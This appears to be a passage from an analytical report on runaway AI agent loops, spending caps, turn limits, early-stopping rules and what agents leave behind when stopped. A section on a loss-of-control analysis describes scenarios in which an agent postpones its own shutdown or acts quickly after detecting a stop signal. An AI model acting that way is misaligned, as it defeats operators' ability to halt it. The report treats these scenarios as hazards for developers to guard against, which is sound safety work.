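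The documented losses are fairly small. The largest, reported by one user, was about $2,150. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code because of a loop in the feature that summarizes old context. The discussion of a similar report mentions at least ten related ones. Maintainers often fixed such bugs within a day or two. Khan found no case where anyone stopped an overrun before it cost a user money, but this is largely a result of the method, since people rarely file complaints about money they didn't lose.

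### Would limits have stopped these overruns?

Khan argues that a working spending cap would have limited the loss from all eight mechanisms. This is plausible if the software counts spending correctly. The 22 entries about hard-to-observe costs are a reason for caution, because a budget based on an incomplete count will stop the run too late.

Turn caps are a poor substitute for a spending limit. Khan reproduced one of the retry loops using turn or step caps from three frameworks and a spending target of $0.0054. With an Anthropic model, spending reached as much as 1,395% of the target, though this was only about 7.5 cents and the target was unrealistically low. Khan's own budget software stayed under the target with this model by refusing to make any calls. Still, the test shows that spending can far exceed a target when only the number of calls is capped.

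Agents that share a dollar limit can exceed it, as with Codex's token budget. Suppose a job has $1 left and five subagents each want to make a call that costs $0.80. If all five check the balance before any of them records its spending, all five calls go ahead and the job spends $4. In Khan's test of this kind of race, a simple shared counter exceeded its limit in all 30 runs, but in none of 30 runs when only one agent at a time could check and update it.

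The remedy is to reserve money before each call. The software estimates the highest price the call could have, subtracts that amount from the budget, and refunds the difference afterward. The first subagent to request a call reserves $0.80, which leaves $0.20, so the software refuses the other four. Software that checks spending after each response can't block calls this way. The drawback is that with cautious estimates, an agent may have to stop or wait while much of its budget is unspent. Khan's default method reserves four to six times what calls actually cost. Reservations also can't guarantee that spending stays within the budget when hidden reasoning is billed, because the usual limit on a reply's length doesn't cap those tokens.

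### The $47,000 loop

The most widely repeated story about a runaway loop describes a much larger incident than any in Khan's catalogue. Two agents supposedly spent 11 days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill.

Okodi's *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working* traces the story to a Medium post by the engineer Teja Kusireddy. The news site Tech Startups reported it in November 2025. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes it to a company called GetOnStack, which had built four agents to help users research market data. Agent A asked agent B for help, B asked A for clarification, and neither could break the cycle.

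The published weekly costs were $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to $25,658. That leaves $21,342, or 45% of the $47,000 total, unexplained. Okodi says the rest was infrastructure and computing that the original account didn't itemize. However, Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* describes the whole $47,000 as spending on model calls. If that is right, the weekly figures are incomplete or wrong.

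The source also had a commercial interest, since GetOnStack was developing a platform to prevent this kind of failure. A condensed version of the original article, Data Party THU's *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, includes a mock-up of a deployment tool with built-in cost limits. ZenML points out that the original article was promotional and that the company's claims about its product had not been independently verified. Okodi is building a monitoring product as well, and Anhaia's article ends by recommending a guide to AI agents.

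Later accounts add detail, but none includes an invoice, a log or a second witness. Okodi describes an analysis agent and a verification agent arguing over data sources and confidence intervals, but admits that the names are illustrative and that the exchange is based on how such systems typically fail. Anhaia notes that the Medium post mentions only "four LangChain agents", but still reports that the verifier kept asking for clarification of "section 3.2". By August 2026, *When Two AI Agents Talk to Each Other for Eleven Days* (Goryachev, 2026) was calling the episode "a real documented incident".

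Something like the $47,000 incident may well have happened. Fourteen of the faults that IAL-Scan found were conversations between agents with no limit on turns, so the mechanism is realistic. But the story is best treated as one interested party's uncorroborated account, and its figure shouldn't be used to estimate what a typical runaway loop costs. A second large figure is no better supported. It comes from Pulse Augur's *AWS Bedrock user hit with $30K bill from Claude AI agent loop*, a machine-written summary of a report in The Register.

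If the account is accurate, it is another case where the placement of the limit matters. Okodi argues that a cap of 50 steps per task would have stopped the loop, which is true if one counter covers the whole conversation. But if each agent had its own cap and restarted its count with every message, neither would have reached 50.

Anhaia suggests stopping a run when an agent makes the same tool call with the same input twice. This check takes little compute, but it would never catch two agents that reword their questions slightly each time, and it would stop an agent that is working normally when it runs the tests, edits a file and runs the tests again. Anhaia recommends a higher threshold for calls that legitimately repeat, so somebody has to identify those calls in advance.

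### Could a checker do what static analysis does for flight software?

IAL-Scan looks like the agent equivalent of the tools that check loop bounds in flight code, but it treats doubtful cases in the opposite way. Under Holzmann's Rule 2, a loop fails if the tool can't prove its bound, so a clean result means every loop the tool covers has a proven bound. IAL-Scan leaves out many doubtful cases to avoid swamping developers with false alarms, so a fault may still be there when it reports none.

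In each of the six false positives, the reviewers found a real limit that IAL-Scan had missed, such as a counter outside the loop body or a framework default of three iterations. Under Rule 2, these loops would still be violations, and the programmer would have to move the limit to where the tool could detect it.

A checker that approves software for release should also give the same answer every time. IAL-Scan's static stage produced the same 340 candidates in all three runs, but its GPT-5.5 stage kept all 68 confirmed faults in the first run, 64 in the second and 60 in the third. The three other models that the researchers tried in place of GPT-5.5 kept between 41 and 54. The same code could therefore fail the check on one run and pass it on the next.

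Developers could skip the model and use only the static stage, which takes about four seconds per project. The researchers counted 80% of its reports as false alarms, but the stage is still usable because the 264 flagged projects averaged only 1.3 reports each. A developer could add a counter to each flagged loop, or mark a harmless one with a comment, as JPL requires for its server loops. This would be a useful routine check, but it wouldn't prove that every loop is bounded, because IAL-Scan can't follow every call in a Python program and accepts limits from configuration settings that someone may change after the check.

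Checking would be easier if developers designed agent software for it, as flight programmers do. Khan's budget software, for example, uses a feature of the Rust programming language that lets the compiler enforce that a program uses a value at most once. If a program splits a $10 budget into $6 and $4 for two subagents, and another line tries to spend the original $10, the program won't compile. Khan wrote nine small programs that broke the rules in different ways, and the compiler rejected all nine. A programmer therefore can't create the race between subagents by accidentally giving them all the same budget.

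The compiler checks only the budget bookkeeping. The program must still compare each call's estimated price with the remaining budget at runtime, and neither check catches a call that bypasses the budget. Few existing agents could use the method, because none of the 21 projects in the catalogue is written in Rust and most are in Python.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* recommends that existing frameworks set default budgets wherever one step can send work back to another, and warn about any cycle that no budget covers. A framework could go further and make every model call and paid tool call draw on a single budget for the job. A checker would then only have to confirm that no such call bypasses the budget, which is much simpler than finding a separate bound for every loop.

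## How much good work fixed limits cut off

A turn cap ends runaway loops, but it also ends runs that would have succeeded with more turns. Nearly all the research on how often this happens uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. For each one, the agent writes a patch, a set of changes to the project's code, and succeeds if the patch passes tests it hasn't been shown. The studies all find that a tight cap saves money, but they differ on how many successes it prevents. Much of that difference depends on whether the agent is told about the cap.

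### A fixed cap and a cap with one extension

In *More with Less*, Gao and Peng (2025) tested turn caps on 100 of these tasks with three models from 2025. They first ran each model without a limit and recorded how many turns each task took. They then set caps at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of those turn counts. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the 75th percentile was 64 turns, so about three quarters of its unlimited runs finished within 64 turns. In the capped runs, the scaffold added the number of turns left to every tool result.

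They also tried a lower cap with one extension. An agent that used up its first allowance got enough extra turns to reach the next percentile and was told about them. The table gives the tasks solved out of 100 and the total cost.

| Cap | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75, $585 | 63, $408 | 62, $322 |
| 25th percentile | 60, $313 | 26, $51 | 49, $120 |
| 50th percentile | 63, $384 | 52, $82 | 57, $163 |
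| 25th, extended to 50th | 64, $324 | 55, $78 | 57, $123 |
| 75th percentile | 71, $447 | 65, $129 | 57, $198 |
| 50th, extended to 75th | 70, $387 | 64, $98 | 59, $174 |

Gao and Peng recommend the 75th percentile as the best fixed cap. This cap cut costs by 24% to 68%, while Claude solved four fewer tasks, GPT 4.1 solved five fewer and Gemini solved two more. The savings are large partly because the longest runs cost the most. Gemini's cap removed 28% of its turns but 65% of its input tokens. The researchers had switched off caching, so an operator who uses it would probably save less.

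The extension did even better, solving about as many tasks as the higher fixed cap for 6% to 24% less money. Gao and Peng attribute the savings to giving extra turns only to the tasks that need them. That can't fully explain the savings, because an agent that finishes an easy task in 20 turns stops there under either rule. Every unfinished run receives the extension, so the maximum is the same too. If the agents had behaved identically, the two rules would have cost the same. The difference must come from chance or from the smaller number in the reminders.

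One of their examples supports the second explanation. With a fixed cap of 64 turns, Claude spent more than 30 on a complicated test script and ran out before producing a patch. With 52 turns and a 12-turn extension, it edited the necessary files one by one and used the extra turns to check the result. But in ten runs under each rule, Claude succeeded four times with the extension and twice with the fixed cap, a difference too small to rule out chance.

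The reported costs at the tightest caps may also be too low. The study allowed up to three attempts per task if the agent produced no patch. With the cap at the 25th percentile, or 19 turns, Gemini produced no patch on 63 tasks. Three full attempts at each of those tasks would take 3,591 turns, but the reported total for all 100 tasks is 1,749. Either the totals leave out repeated attempts, or runs that reached the cap weren't repeated.

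### Replaying recorded runs

In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of stopping agents at different points. They recorded about 6,000 runs by eight open models, then replayed the commands in the original environment without calling the model. They saved the patch after each command and later scored it with the hidden tests. This let them calculate what an agent would have submitted, and at what cost, if a rule had stopped it after any given command.

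Using replays is much more precise than comparing separate runs, which differ by chance even under the same rule. For one of their stopping rules, Yang and colleagues calculate that detecting a change of two percentage points in the success rate takes 56 tasks with replays and about 1,200 with separate runs. Gao and Peng compared separate runs on 100 tasks, so the differences of a few tasks that they found are weak evidence.

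Yang and colleagues tried a cap at the 75th percentile on runs by the model Qwen3.6-27B. It saved 13% to 21% of the cost but lowered the success rate by 8 to 16 percentage points. When they assumed that the scaffold would submit the current patch at the cap, the loss shrank to at most 4.3 points for the same saving. Much of the loss therefore came from working patches that the agent hadn't yet submitted.

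These figures use an early scoring method that overlooked some of the agents' changes. Yang and colleagues later corrected their main results, which raised some success rates by up to seven points, but they didn't recalculate the comparison with the cap.

### Reminders explain much of the difference

The loss of 8 to 16 points is larger than in Gao and Peng's results, where no model lost more than five tasks out of 100 at the same percentile, but the two studies tested different things. Yang and colleagues present their cap as Gao and Peng's rule, but that rule includes reminders. A replay can't include them, because an agent that had seen them might have acted differently. The replay therefore measures the effect of a cap that the agent gets no warning about.

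Gao and Peng also estimated the effect of a silent cap by rescoring their unlimited runs, counting a success as a failure if it had taken more turns than the cap allowed.

| Tasks solved out of 100, with a cap at the 75th percentile | No cap | Cap with reminders | Silent cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75 | 71 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63 | 65 | 54 |
| GPT 4.1 | 62 | 57 | 54 |

The silent cap, which the agents didn't know about, lost 12, 9 and 8 tasks. This is within the range that Yang and colleagues found, so the studies largely agree on the effect of such a cap. With reminders, agents finished sooner, and the number of tasks without a patch fell from about 25 to three or four. At the 25th percentile, the reminders made an even bigger difference for Claude, which solved 60 tasks with them and would have solved 24 without them.

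*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) reports a similar problem in a scaffold with a limit of 120 commands. Without a running count, agents tended to use all 120 commands exploring and submit nothing. A count adds almost no overhead, so any scaffold with a cap should probably include one.

The reminders may not explain the whole difference between the studies. The studies used different models and scaffolds, and Gao and Peng's repeated attempts may have made up for some runs that the cap cut off. Nobody has run the same model with and without reminders under the same cap.

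Reminders and extensions can't make up for a cap that is too low. In *EET*, Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested the extension from the 25th to the 50th percentile on two newer models, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. Costs fell by 41% on average, but success rates fell by 10.7 points. Gao and Peng's own models also solved 5 to 11 fewer tasks under that rule than with no cap, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Guo and colleagues didn't test the extension to the 75th percentile. They took their percentiles from a separate set of tasks, as an operator setting a cap for future work would have to do.

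### Stopping when the tests pass

Yang and colleagues compared the turn cap with two rules that use the agent's own tests. One is to submit the patch the first time those tests pass. The other is to submit it only after they pass twice with no code changes in between.

These rules can save money because agents often keep working after they have finished. In mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold in which the agent acts by typing commands, Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands after its first passing test. Those commands accounted for 42% of the cost of the runs. In at least 80% of the runs, the model submitted the patch it already had.

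Stopping at the first pass saved 24% to 31% but lost up to 3.9 points. In a final test on 386 new runs, stopping at the second pass saved 22.8% and lost 1.0 point. By the original scoring, stopping at the second pass saved about as much as the cap at the 75th percentile and lost less than the version of that cap that discards unfinished work.

Even so, the second rule failed the standard that the researchers had set in advance. They wanted to show non-inferiority, meaning that the rule is at most a chosen margin worse than running to the end, here two points. The estimated loss was 1.0 point, but the whole 95% confidence interval had to lie within the margin, and it didn't. Before the researchers corrected their scoring error, the rule had passed with an estimated loss of zero. The corrected result doesn't show that the rule does serious harm, but it leaves open a loss of more than two points.

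The same rule can be nearly harmless in one scaffold and costly in another. Yang and colleagues break the loss into three factors:

```
loss = share of runs the rule stops
     × share of those in which the agent would have changed the patch later
     × net share of those changes that would have repaired it
```

In SWE-agent, a more elaborate scaffold, the rule that waits for two passes stopped 88% of runs. The agent would have changed its patch later in 40% of these, and on balance 8% of the changes would have turned a failure into a success. The rule therefore lowered the success rate by 0.88 × 0.40 × 0.08, or 2.8 points, and saved 54%. In mini-SWE-agent, the agent changed its patch later in only 10% of stopped runs, and the loss over all recorded runs was 0.3 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping it early raised its success rate by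 0.9 points.

An operator can measure the first two factors from ordinary runs, but measuring the third requires an independent check of whether each patch works. The rule is also of little use for agents that rarely see their tests pass. It would have stopped at most 6% of runs for three model families, including Gemma 4.

Asking the agent whether it had finished didn't work. At its first passing test, Qwen3.6-27B agreed to submit in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. When it continued, its patch already passed the hidden tests 61% to 72% of the time. Training the model to imitate the two-pass rule worked better, saving 30% with an average loss of 1.2 points, but this also did not establish non-inferiority.

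### Runs that needed more than 60 turns

A cap well above the median run length can still cut off good work. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, the study that forecast spending from a single trial run, covered 2,700 runs by the model Kimi K3 on five tasks. The median run took between 12 and 38 turns, depending on the task. The first version of the experiment had a cap of 60 turns, which cut off 112 runs, or about 4%. Of those, 108 completed when they were repeated with a cap of 120.

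The model solved four of the tasks at least 98% of the time and the fifth 86%, so most of the runs that the first cap stopped would probably have succeeded. The repeats were new runs, however, so some may have finished sooner by luck.

The lower cap mostly stopped runs that started from sparse task descriptions, which take more turns. Cutting a full description down to a short user story raised the number of turns by 16%. A company that sets its cap using carefully written test requests could therefore cut off more of the runs started by customers who write only a sentence or two.

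### Why failed runs are longer

A cap would mostly cut off failures if failed runs were usually the long ones. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared the lengths of 9,374 runs by 19 agents, nearly all of which had attempted the same 500 tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by between 14% and 112%. But the result reversed when different agents were compared on the same task. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6.

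Both results can be true because hard tasks take longer and fail more often. Suppose two agents each attempt ten easy tasks and ten hard ones. The careful agent takes 34 steps on each easy task and 64 on each hard one, and it solves nine easy tasks and five hard ones. The hasty agent takes 30 steps on each easy task and 60 on each hard one, and it solves seven easy tasks and two hard ones.

| | Average steps, successes | Average steps, failures |
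|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 45 | 59 |
| Hasty agent | 37 | 52 |

Each agent's failed runs are longer than its successful ones, because most failures occur on hard tasks. But on any task that only the careful agent solves, the successful run is four steps longer than the failed one. In the real data, the better agents tended to read more code before editing and to spend more of their steps on testing.

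The comparison on the same task is between different agents, so it doesn't prove that extra steps cause success. Yang and colleagues compared runs of a single agent on the same task. When one run succeeded and the other failed, the more expensive run was the successful one in 36% to 58% of pairs, depending on the set of tasks. For a given agent and task, length seems to be a weak predictor of success.

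A long run isn't necessarily a failing one. A single cap for all tasks mainly stops runs on the hard ones, where even successful runs take longest. It is better to set separate caps for different kinds of work, based on the run lengths for each, because a cap that leaves plenty of room for small fixes could stop most runs on new features.

### Predicting success or failure

A more selective rule would stop only the runs that are going to fail. With perfect hindsight, Yang and colleagues could have cut the cost of running Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent by 75% without losing any successes. About half of that saving would have come from stopping successful runs as soon as their patch was correct, and the rest from abandoning the 30% of runs that never succeeded.

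In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models to recognize failing runs. At step 5 and every third step after that, their monitor reads the agent's last three actions and results and estimates the chance that the run will fail. It ends the run if the estimate exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set so that it would have stopped at most 5% of successful runs in an earlier sample.

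On SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.6 Luna, the monitor let 99% of the successful runs finish but stopped only 5% of the failing ones. The cost per success, including the monitor's own cost, fell by 4.5%. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the cost per success fell by 24%, but the monitor stopped 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded (28%). Its threshold was meant to stop only 5% of such runs, but that limit did not hold on these unfamiliar tasks. An operator should look at the share of successful runs lost as well as the cost per success, which can fall even when many are lost.

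The monitor still outperformed a count of steps, which ranked failures no better than chance. The comparison puts step counts at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers compared only moments at which runs had spent similar amounts. They also tried large models as monitors. Claude Opus 5 predicted failures best, but its checks on 425 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $127 and raised the cost per success by 35%.

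Guo and colleagues' system, EET, instead stores summaries of earlier successful fixes and shows the agent the most similar one. After each edit or test, the model rates its confidence in the patch from 0 to 100, and the run ends if the rating exceeds 90. For scaffolds that write several candidate patches, EET also stops making new ones if the rating falls below 40. Across six combinations of model and scaffold, EET cut costs by 19% to 55% and lowered the success rate by at most 0.2 points.

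This is the best result of any of the methods, but it comes from separate runs on 500 tasks, which Yang and colleagues calculate is too few to reliably detect a loss of two points. When Guo and colleagues removed the stored examples from one scaffold but kept the early stopping, the success rate fell by 10.4 points. A company with no record of similar work might therefore get the lower success rate.

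Outside coding, the evidence comes mainly from *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, the study of repeated drafting. Its loop stops when two revisions in a row barely change the meaning, as measured by software that turns text into numbers. On 60 questions, this rule used 38% fewer tokens than always running six rounds, with almost no change in measured quality. But a cap of three rounds used 53% fewer tokens with no measurable loss, and a single round used 86% fewer and scored slightly higher. Adding a model to judge the quality of every draft more than doubled the cost. The questions had short answers and the model was small, so revision could do little to improve the answers. The experiment shows that a stopping rule should have to beat a low cap as well as a high one.

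### Choosing a cap from run lengths

An operator with records of past runs can estimate what each cap would cost. Suppose 1,000 runs with no cap have the lengths below. The costs follow the earlier example, in which the context starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 500 per turn. Input costs $3 per million tokens without caching, and the table leaves out output costs.

| Turns needed | Runs | Successes | Cost per run |
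|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 250 | 200 | $0.89 |
| 40 | 500 | 350 | $2.37 |
| 80 | 200 | 110 | $7.14 |
| 160 | 40 | 18 | $23.88 |
| 320 | 10 | 2 | $86.16 |

Of the 1,000 runs, 680 succeed. The 75th percentile is 40 turns, meaning 750 runs finish within a 40-turn cap. The 95th percentile is 80 turns and the 99th is 160. The results below assume that the cap is silent and the scaffold discards unfinished work.

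| Cap | Successes lost | Total cost | Most one run can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 turns (75th percentile) | 130 | $1,999 | $2.37 |
| 80 turns (95th percentile) | 20 | $3,191 | $7.14 |
| 160 turns (99th percentile) | 2 | $4,028 | $23.88 |
| None | 0 | $4,651 | No limit |

The operator should choose a cap by what each additional success costs, rather than by the average cost per success, which is lowest ($3.63) at the lowest cap. Raising the cap from 40 turns to 80 adds 110 successes for $1,192, or about $11 each. Going from 80 to 160 adds 18 for $837, or about $47 each. Removing the cap adds two for $623, or about $311 each, and leaves runs with no turn limit. The best of these caps is 80 turns if a finished task is worth $20, and 160 if it is worth $100.

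In this example, a cap at the 99th percentile loses 0.3% of the successes and limits every run to $23.88. An operator who mainly worries about runaway loops gets nearly all the protection at that level. A lower cap would save more money but lose more successes, so choosing one requires evidence of what those successes are worth.

The records have to include runs longer than the cap under consideration. If an old cap stopped every long run at 60 turns, the data can't show how many would have finished within 80. Estimating the highest percentiles also takes many runs. With 100 past runs, there is a 37% chance that none is longer than the true 99th percentile, in which case the operator would probably set the cap too low. With 300 runs, the chance is about 5%.

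Costs vary less when an agent repeats the same task, so a cap can be closer to the typical cost. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, repeated runs with the same description and effort setting typically differed from their average by a factor of 1.34. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a ceiling of twice the typical cost would stop only about 1% of runs. When the typical cost is forecast from one trial run, the same study suggests multiplying the forecast by 1.9 to cover 90% of settings. Using both margins gives a ceiling of about 3.8 times the forecast.

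Operators should also check which of their limits takes effect first. *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark in which coding agents compete over several rounds, allows 30 turns and $1 per round. Agents almost never reached the dollar limit, but some models often ran out of turns. If the limits were meant only to control spending, a higher turn cap would have given those models more room while the dollar limit still applied.

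### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments used the strongest models now available. Gao and Peng's three models date from 2025. Yang and colleagues used only open models, with extended reasoning switched off where possible, and warn that they haven't tested whether their results hold for leading commercial agents. Stronger models might waste fewer turns, and then a cap would save less. They might also make better use of reminders, or succeed at harder tasks that take longer, so it's hard to guess even which way the results would change.

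The tasks are narrow as well. Most are repairs to public Python projects, which take an agent tens of turns, sometimes a few hundred, and are checked by hidden tests. Kumar found that cost depends mostly on the number of turns, but considers it an open question whether agents can take fewer turns and still complete as many tasks.

There seem to be no controlled comparisons of caps for tasks that last days. Carlini's compiler cost $20,000, so running a hundred projects of that size would cost $2 million for each cap tested. Replays would save the cost of running the model again, but researchers would need a way to score thousands of half-finished versions of a large program, many of which wouldn't run. Percentiles are little help either, because few operators have hundreds of comparable projects to measure. For now, anyone who sets a cap on a job of several days is mostly guessing how much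 good work it might cut off.

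## What should happen when an agent reaches a limit

If a cap stops an agent that was only reading files, the operator loses one possible success, but can lose much more if the agent was partway through changing something. Because stopping has risks, anyone who sets a limit also has to decide what the run leaves behind on reaching it.

Flight engineers plan for limits and faults. Under Holzmann's rules, a loop that reaches its bound returns an error, and the calling function has to check for it and recover. A spacecraft that detects a serious fault can switch to safe mode, in which it typically suspends its scientific work, keeps its power and communications going, and waits for instructions from Earth. Safe mode is an example of a safe state, a condition in which operators can leave a system without causing harm. An agent loop has no built-in safe state, so what it leaves behind when it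 stops depends on its last few tool calls.

### A migration stopped at 60%

Suppose an agent has to convert the stored prices of an online shop's 100,000 orders from dollars to cents, a kind of change programmers call a database migration. The agent spends 20 turns preparing, which includes making a backup and closing the shop so that no new orders arrive. It then multiplies the prices by 100, processing 1,000 orders per turn. Finally, it installs a version of the shop's software that expects cents and reopens the shop.

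The operator has capped the agent at 80 turns, a limit meant for smaller jobs, so the scaffold stops it after batch 60. The database now holds 60,000 prices in cents and 40,000 in dollars. The old software would show a converted $25 order as $2,500, and the new software would show an unconverted one as 25 cents. Neither version is usable, so the shop stays closed. Restarting from the first batch would make things worse, because the agent would multiply the 60,000 converted prices by 100 again. The company would have been better off if the migration had finished or never begun.

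### Stopping as a control action

Safety engineers have a method for finding the ways in which a command can be dangerous, and it works for commands to stop as well. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no part has broken. The analyst maps who or what controls each part of a system and lists the commands that each controller can give. For every command, the analyst then asks whether harm could follow in any of four cases:

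1. The controller doesn't give the command.
2. The controller gives it.
3. The command comes too early, too late or out of order.
4. The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

The last case concerns commands that act over a period of time, such as braking a car or converting a table of prices from dollars to cents. If the conversion stops too soon, some prices are in cents and the rest are still in dollars. If it runs too long and starts again at the first batch, it converts some prices twice, so 25 dollars becomes 250,000 cents instead of 2,500.

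*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a coding agent inside an AI company. The company is a composite based on public documents from several developers. In the paper's model, a software engineer and a safety team can each kill the agent. The unsafe actions it lists include failing to kill an agent that has stopped responding, killing one that is working normally, and killing one before it is clear that it has stopped responding.

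The analysis leaves the fourth case blank for all seven commands. That is reasonable for a kill command, which takes effect at once, but less convincing for the agent's own shell commands, which can run for minutes and which a kill can cut short. The half-finished migration is an example of this fourth case.

The danger does appear in the next step of the analysis, which lists how each unsafe action could lead to a loss. A language model generated about 250 scenarios, the researchers checked them, and a separate instance of the model grouped them into general types. One type is a stop that interrupts an operation "between its destructive and constructive phases". Other types cover locks that a killed program never released and processes that keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. For example, if the agent had put the price conversion in a separate script, killing the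 agent might leave the script running, with no agent to install the new software afterward.

Carlucci and colleagues don't estimate how likely or serious any of these scenarios is, because the necessary data aren't public. Their work is most useful as a checklist for developers who have considered whether they can stop an agent but not what happens if they do.

### What each response leaves behind

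A scaffold can respond to a limit in at least six ways, some of which can be combined.

| Response | State of the migration | What helps with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate kill | Mixed prices, shop closed | Whatever the logs happen to contain |
| Error return | Mixed prices, shop closed | The calling program knows about the limit and can restore the backup |
| Pause with saved state | Mixed prices, shop closed | The agent can continue from batch 61 |
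| Warning before the limit | Original prices, shop open, if the warning comes early enough | The agent's remaining turns |
| Forced final answer | Mixed prices, shop closed | A written answer, which may be wrong |
| Handover to a person | Mixed prices, shop closed | A note about the work and somebody to act on it |

Only the warning gives the agent a chance to repair the data before stopping. The other responses differ in how easily someone can repair the data later.

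An immediate kill is the right response when an agent is doing harm, because delay adds to the damage. The kill shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Carlucci and colleagues list scenarios in which an unresponsive program puts off its own shutdown indefinitely, or a program detects the stop signal and acts quickly before it takes effect. When the agent is only over budget, an error return is better, because it ends the run just as reliably and gives the calling program the reason.

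Anthropic's toolkit returns different errors for the turn limit and the dollar limit, and reports how the model's last message ended. If that message was a tool request, the agent was probably partway through a task, though the error doesn't show what the tool had already changed. In the migration, the calling program could restore the backup and reopen the shop. The company would lose 60 turns of work, but no orders. This approach is close to the flight rule, and it works only if somebody has written the recovery code in advance.

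Anthropic's hosted agent service pauses a session that reaches its spending limit. In *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) gave a market research agent a cap of 10 cents. The service checks spending between model requests, so the session paused at 12 cents, after 11 tool calls and before the agent had written anything. The service kept the agent's files, tool state and conversation. When Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent resumed the interrupted turn and finished the report at a total cost of $1.83. If the service had ended the session instead, the first 12 cents would have been wasted.

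A pause suits research because a half-finished report harms nobody. In the migration, a pause keeps the shop closed until somebody responds, which could take all night. The saved state can also go out of date. If one engineer restores the backup and another, unaware of this, raises the cap, the agent continues from batch 61 and converts only the last 40,000 prices, which leaves the earlier ones unconverted. A resumed agent should check the data before it changes anything.

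### When a warning has to arrive

A warning helps only if the agent still has enough turns to reach a safe state. Suppose it takes one turn to undo each batch, one to reopen the shop and one to send the final reply. After turn 49, the agent has converted 29 batches, so it needs 31 turns to undo its work and finish, which is exactly how many it has left. Any later warning comes too late, even though the agent has used only 61% of its turns.

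If the agent can restore the whole backup in one turn, it needs only three turns, and a warning after turn 77 is early enough. When to warn the agent therefore depends on how long it takes to return to a safe state, as in runtime assurance. A warning at a fixed percentage of the budget may come too late to help with one job and earlier than necessary for another.

### Forced answers from a video agent

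*Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about long videos by calling tools that find scenes, read on-screen text or transcribe speech. Some runs got stuck repeating nearly the same tool calls until they ended without an answer. Warnings and forced answers worked well in this system, where stopping leaves nothing to repair.

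The researchers capped each run at 125 steps. Each tool call takes three steps (the model call, the tool request and the tool's execution), so the cap allows about 42 tool calls. At 65%, 80% and 90% of the limit, the scaffold reports how many steps are left and prompts the agent to stop rechecking and commit to an answer. When too few steps remain for another tool call, the scaffold turns off the tools, and the model has to reply in text.

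How often runs failed to finish depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 always finished on the five benchmarks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro left 217 questions unanswered, about 4.5% of the total if it attempted every question in the test sets. The researchers used those unanswered questions to test the limits with a third model, Kimi K2.6. Every run produced an answer when warnings and forced answers were on.

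| Step limit | Correct answers | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 41.9% | 37,500 |
| 100 | 42.9% | 37,800 |
| 125 | 43.8% | 42,000 |
| 150 | 42.9% | 44,700 |

Accuracy peaked at 43.8% with a limit of 125, but that limit produced only two more correct answers than 100 or 150, and four more than 75. Chance could easily explain these differences. A limit of 100 was almost as accurate and used 10% fewer tokens.

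The warnings made a larger difference. Without them, 32 of the 217 runs at the 125-step limit gave no answer, and accuracy was 35.0%. Three of the 32 had tool errors, but the other 29 ran out of steps without answering, which forced answers should have prevented. The same component handles warnings and forced answers, so the researchers may have switched off both. If so, the experiment can't show which one caused the improvement.

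The source of the gain is also unclear. The warnings raised the number of correct answers from 76 to 95. If all 19 extra correct answers came from the 32 runs that had given no answer, those runs would have been right 59% of the time, compared with 41% for the runs that finished without warnings. Part of the gain therefore probably came from chance or from better answers to other questions.

A benchmark scores a wrong answer the same as a missing one, but a wrong answer may be worse for a user. A missing answer is an obvious failure, while a forced guess can look like any other answer. With the 125-step limit, 122 of the 217 answers were wrong. A scaffold that forces answers should at least label them as forced.

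Forcing the agent to answer would work poorly for the migration because the agent would lose the tools it needs to undo its work. Even the first warning, at 65%, would come at turn 52, three turns too late to undo the batches one by one.

### Reserving time for a handover

A run that stops without leaving a record can waste all the work it has done. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that if every run starts from the same place with the same budget, a job that needs more than that budget can never finish.

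Their remedy is to reserve part of the time limit for a written handover. If the limit is *W* and the reserve is *r*, then

```
time for work (W − r) + time for the handover (r) = W
```

With a one-hour limit and a five-minute reserve, the program stops the work at 55 minutes and gives the agent the last five to describe what it did. Granting five extra minutes would be simpler, but the run would then take 65 minutes when the operator had approved 60.

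An agent writes a handover note when it reaches any budget limit or is stopped for making no progress. A stuck agent's account of what it tried can be especially useful. The emergency kill switch doesn't trigger a handover, because a person who uses it wants the agent to stop immediately. If the agent fails to write the note, the run still ends as an ordinary halt.

The gate can still run past the limit because the program never interrupts a check. If the gate starts at minute 54 and takes ten minutes, the run ends at minute 64.

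A five-minute reserve may be enough for the agent to write that batches 1 to 60 are in cents, the shop is closed and a backup exists, but it may be too short to undo those batches. An operator who wants the agent to clean up before it stops needs a larger reserve, based on how long the cleanup takes.

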